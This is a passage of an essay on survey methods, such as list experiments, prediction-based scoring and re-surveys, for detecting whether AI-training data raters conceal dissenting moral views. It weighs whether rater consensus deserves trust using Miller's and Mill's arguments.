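A list experiment can give a better estimate than a direct question even when it can't prove that the direct question is biased. By the corrected figures, with 2,000 people, the list estimate tends to be closer to the truth if the direct question's bias exceeds 3.9 points. This helps a project that already has good reason to expect heavy concealment, but not one trying to find out whether people are concealing their views.

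Better designs need fewer raters. In a double list experiment, every rater answers two lists of different everyday actions, and the sensitive item appears on one of them, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance, so about 2,900 raters per group would be enough, instead of 5,700. A project can also choose everyday items that rarely go together, so that most people's counts are similar. It should avoid lists on which many people would count everything, because a rater who answers "five" reveals a view on the lie.

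The method makes two main assumptions. The first, "no liars", is that raters count the sensitive item honestly. The list hides their answer only from the client, so it won't help raters who don't want to admit the view even privately. The second, "no design effects", is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how raters judge the other items. This is doubtful for moral questions, because a comforting lie might make reading a partner's messages seem worse by comparison.

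Careless raters can also create the appearance of hidden dissent. Suppose nobody hides anything, but 10% of raters answer with about half the length of the list instead of counting. They would average 2 on the four-item list and 2.5 on the five-item list, which adds 5 points to the estimate. The other 90% would add 6.6 points, giving an estimate of 11.6% when the true figure is 7.3%. A project can reduce this problem by adding to the shorter list a fifth item that practically nobody thinks wrong, such as wearing a blue shirt.

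When raters hide opposite views, their misreporting can cancel out. Religious raters might hide their objection to the lie from a secular client, while other raters hide their acceptance of it because they think the client is religious. The overall list estimate could then equal the estimate from direct questioning, even though both groups misreported. Estimating each group separately would reveal this but requires far more people. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference in prevalence between two groups only if it exceeds 20 percentage points.

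List experiments have revealed concealment where the effect was large. Blair and colleagues describe a survey after Kenya's 2007 election in which the list estimate of how many people's votes were swayed by money was clearly higher than the estimate from direct questions. The two estimates were similar for receiving money, so people apparently admitted taking it more readily than being influenced by it.

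### Predictions of other people's answers

Another approach is to ask raters for their own answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use these guesses to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than people predicted, so the method selects it.

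This "surprisingly popular" rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions with checkable answers, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. If raters predicted 5% dissent on the comforting lie and 7.3% dissented, the rule would select "wrong", but this wouldn't establish that the lie is wrong. The method's guarantee assumes that there is a best answer and that people's votes and predictions reflect evidence about it.

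The predictions might still help reveal hidden dissent. People tend to treat their own view as evidence about what others think, so a rater who secretly objects to the lie may predict more dissent than one who accepts it. Suppose objectors predict 30% on average and other raters predict 10%. If 52 of the 927 raters who answered "not wrong" were hidden objectors, the average prediction among the 927 would be 11.1% instead of 10%. If individual predictions had a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison with the first cohort would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than that 1.1-point difference. Recent converts could also produce the same increase if they still expected others to hold their old view.

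Predictions are more promising as part of a payment scheme. Prelec and colleagues recommend a scoring method called the Bayesian truth serum to discourage dishonest answers. It rewards accurate predictions, and scores each answer by

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

If raters predict that 5% will dissent and 7.3% do, each dissenter scores about +0.38 and each member of the majority about −0.02. Unlike an agreement bonus, this scheme can reward a rare answer. But if raters predict 10%, each dissenter scores −0.31, so the scheme doesn't protect dissenters whose view is less common than people thought. The theoretical case for honesty also depends on how raters expect others to behave. Few raters will work through that reasoning, and a promise of equal pay is easier to believe.

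### Written reasons and later questions

Written reasons can reveal reservations that ratings don't show. Someone might answer "not wrong" and then write, "I would never do this myself, but I think this is the answer you want." A project could count such comments in both cohorts, using readers who don't know which cohort each comment came from. This method assumes that people are more candid in writing than in their ratings, which is unlikely if they fear the client, since the client can read both. Some raters will also have a chatbot write their reasons. The method is better at finding missing options, because a rater with nothing to fear will explain that the choices didn't fit.

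A project can also ask the same people again once the pressure has gone, for example by having an independent organization survey them after the final payment without passing on individual answers. People who changed their minds should still say "not wrong", while those who only hid their objection can now say "wrong".

Some raters will switch answers by accident, as the second section showed, so the project should ask everybody again and keep a random group under the old terms for comparison. If raters had been hiding dissent, "wrong" answers would show a larger net rise among those freed from the pressure than in the comparison group.

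Some hidden dissenters will stick to their earlier answer because they want to seem consistent, or because defending it has changed their mind. Others may stay quiet until they learn that people agree with them, like the 52 raters in the example who spoke up only when they expected others to agree. A rise in dissent is therefore stronger evidence that raters had been hiding their views than the lack of a rise is that they sincerely agreed.

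### When agreement deserves trust

If none of these tests finds hidden dissent, the raters' agreement may be sincere, but sincere agreement can still be mistaken. The philosopher Boaz Miller asks when outsiders may treat a scientific consensus as a sign of knowledge if they can't check the claim themselves. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, answers that they may do so when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He gives three conditions that together make this likely:

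1. *Social calibration*: the people who agree share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so they are agreeing about the same thing.
2. *Apparent consilience of evidence*: different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and the group hasn't ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
3. *Social diversity*: the people who agree differ in background, interests and assumptions.

These conditions are meant to rule out other explanations, such as luck, shared bias and deliberate displays of unity. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

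Miller allows for some dissent within a consensus. He imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of believing a claim. All 100 will believe it less than 1% of the time, but at least 90 will believe it about 99% of the time. So the 7.3% who object to the comforting lie don't by themselves show that there is no consensus.

Matching labels are nevertheless unlikely to be consensus in Miller's sense, even on a factual question. He describes consensus as a joint commitment to let a claim stand as the group's position, and raters make no such commitment. He also accepts a distinction between "essential" consensus, which people reach through shared standards, and "accidental" consensus, which they reach separately. The standard example of accidental consensus is agreement among randomly chosen survey respondents, who may understand the question differently and might answer differently if it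 were reworded. In his view, only essential consensus can be based on knowledge.

Moral questions make social calibration even harder. One rater may use "wrong" to mean "forbidden", while another uses it for anything regrettable. Researchers can define the word, but they can't easily make raters share a standard of moral evidence. A rater who judges acts by their consequences will ask whether a lie reduced suffering, which a rater who believes in a duty of honesty may consider irrelevant. The raters in the ETHICS study described in the first section usually agreed on verdicts but chose quite different principles to support them.

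That kind of agreement might support a verdict. If people who start from consequences, duties and religious teaching all conclude that an act is wrong, the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of those starting points. This resembles consilience, but with different moral arguments instead of different kinds of evidence. However, the arguments have to be good, and Miller warns that several independent biases can lead people to the same conclusion. For example, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for about 30 years, partly because a respected scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, and partly because drug companies profited from long-term treatment with antacids.

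Social diversity applies most easily to moral questions. Agreement about lying to the dying deserves more trust if it includes dying people, bereaved relatives, nurses, and people from several religions and countries. A cohort that has lost most of its religiously observant raters is less socially diverse, so its greater agreement is weaker evidence that comforting lies are acceptable.

AI exposure can also make agreement weaker evidence. Miller discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of followers who blindly accept whatever a guru tells them. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Likewise, if 500 raters adopted the same chatbot's answer without thinking about it, a project would have one opinion recorded 500 times. If they considered the chatbot's argument critically before accepting it, their views would be partly independent, and their agreement would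 add some evidence.

All of this assumes that moral views can be better or worse supported. People who think moral judgments only express attitudes will reject the idea of moral knowledge, but they can still ask whether raters understood the question and answered freely. For everyone else, Miller's conditions are a useful checklist. If a consensus fails them, the number of people who hold the majority view is no extra reason to accept it, though the view may still be true.

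### Whether losing a minority view is bad

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of dissent, John Stuart Mill argued that a minority may be right, or partly right, and that a society that silences it loses the chance to correct its mistakes. He thought even a completely false opinion was worth hearing, because people who never have to defend a true belief tend to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. Eventually the belief loses its meaning and its influence on how they live. For example, someone who thinks comforting lies are acceptable but has never heard an objection may not notice that such a lie can deprive a dying person of the chance to say goodbye.

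Mill's argument concerns discussion, however, and when 12.5% of raters click "wrong", the majority doesn't learn why. A few well-written objections would serve his purpose better than many unexplained dissenting labels, which is a good reason for projects to preserve the minority's explanations as well as its share. On Mill's grounds, a fall from 12.5% to 7.3% also matters less than the loss of the last person willing to explain the view.

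The best argument against treating every lost view as a moral loss is that some views disappear because people have learned something. Defences of slavery were once respectable in societies that practised it. Then people who had been enslaved described what it was like, and opponents exposed the excuses made for it. Few people now would regret finding no defenders of slavery in a cohort of raters. Recruiting some to restore the old range of opinion would undo moral progress in order to raise a measure of diversity.

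Miller's conditions help explain why today's agreement that slavery is wrong deserves more trust than the one it replaced. The earlier agreement was among free people and left out the enslaved, who knew most about slavery. People of many countries and religions, including descendants of the enslaved, now reject it, and they argue against it from many different principles. Governments also used force, banning slavery by law and in some places ending it by war. But people today don't reject slavery only because they fear punishment, so this coercion doesn't make their agreement insincere.

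The same history also supports Mill, because opponents of slavery were once the minority in many of those societies. A dataset of majority labels from that time would have recorded their view as an error. Long-lasting agreement does not prove moral learning either. The philosopher Loren Lomasky notes that Kuran cites the centuries-long persistence of the Indian caste system as an example of people misrepresenting their wishes under social pressure.

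Whether the loss of a view is bad depends partly on the view and partly on how it disappeared. If good arguments persuaded the dissenters, they have learned something, and the dataset should show fewer of them. Silencing is harder to defend, because it teaches the dissenters nothing and keeps everyone else from hearing their reasons. Some people would still want social pressure to keep cruel opinions out of public life, but even they have no reason to want a dataset in which the resulting silence counts as a change of mind. A developer can also keep a repugnant answer in the data without training a model to give it.

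### Matching the evidence to a cause

Finding hidden dissent in the second cohort doesn't prove that silencing caused the fall between cohorts. If the same share of the first cohort had hidden their objections, expressed dissent would have understated real dissent both times, and the fall would need another explanation. A project should therefore run its tests for hidden dissent on both cohorts. If it can no longer question the first cohort, it can test the old conditions on part of the second, as the fourth section described.

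The table shows the pattern to expect if a single cause produced all the loss of dissent. "Persuasion" includes any sincere change of mind, and "aggregation" means the minority view disappeared only when the project combined the answers. Several causes may operate together, so if only some of the dissent returned under anonymity, that would point to silencing and at least one other cause.

| Evidence | Persuasion | Silencing | Changed recruitment | Aggregation |
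|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answers from the two cohorts | Dissent falls | Dissent falls | Dissent falls | No fall |
| Raw answers weighted to the same mix of raters | Fall remains | Fall remains | Fall disappears, if the project recorded the traits that changed | No fall |
| Same people asked again under the second cohort's conditions | Fewer dissent | Fewer dissent | About as many dissent | About as many dissent |
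| Anonymous answers, or pay that ignores agreement | Dissent stays low | Dissent returns | Dissent stays low | No change |
| Large list experiment | Matches direct answers | Shows more dissent than direct answers | Matches direct answers | Matches direct answers |
| Written reasons from raters who gave the majority answer | Support the majority answer | Include reservations or objections | Support the majority answer | Support the majority answer |
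| Final labels compared with raw answers | Dissent had already fallen in the raw answers | Dissent had already fallen in the raw answers | Dissent had already fallen in the raw answers | Dissent disappears at this step |
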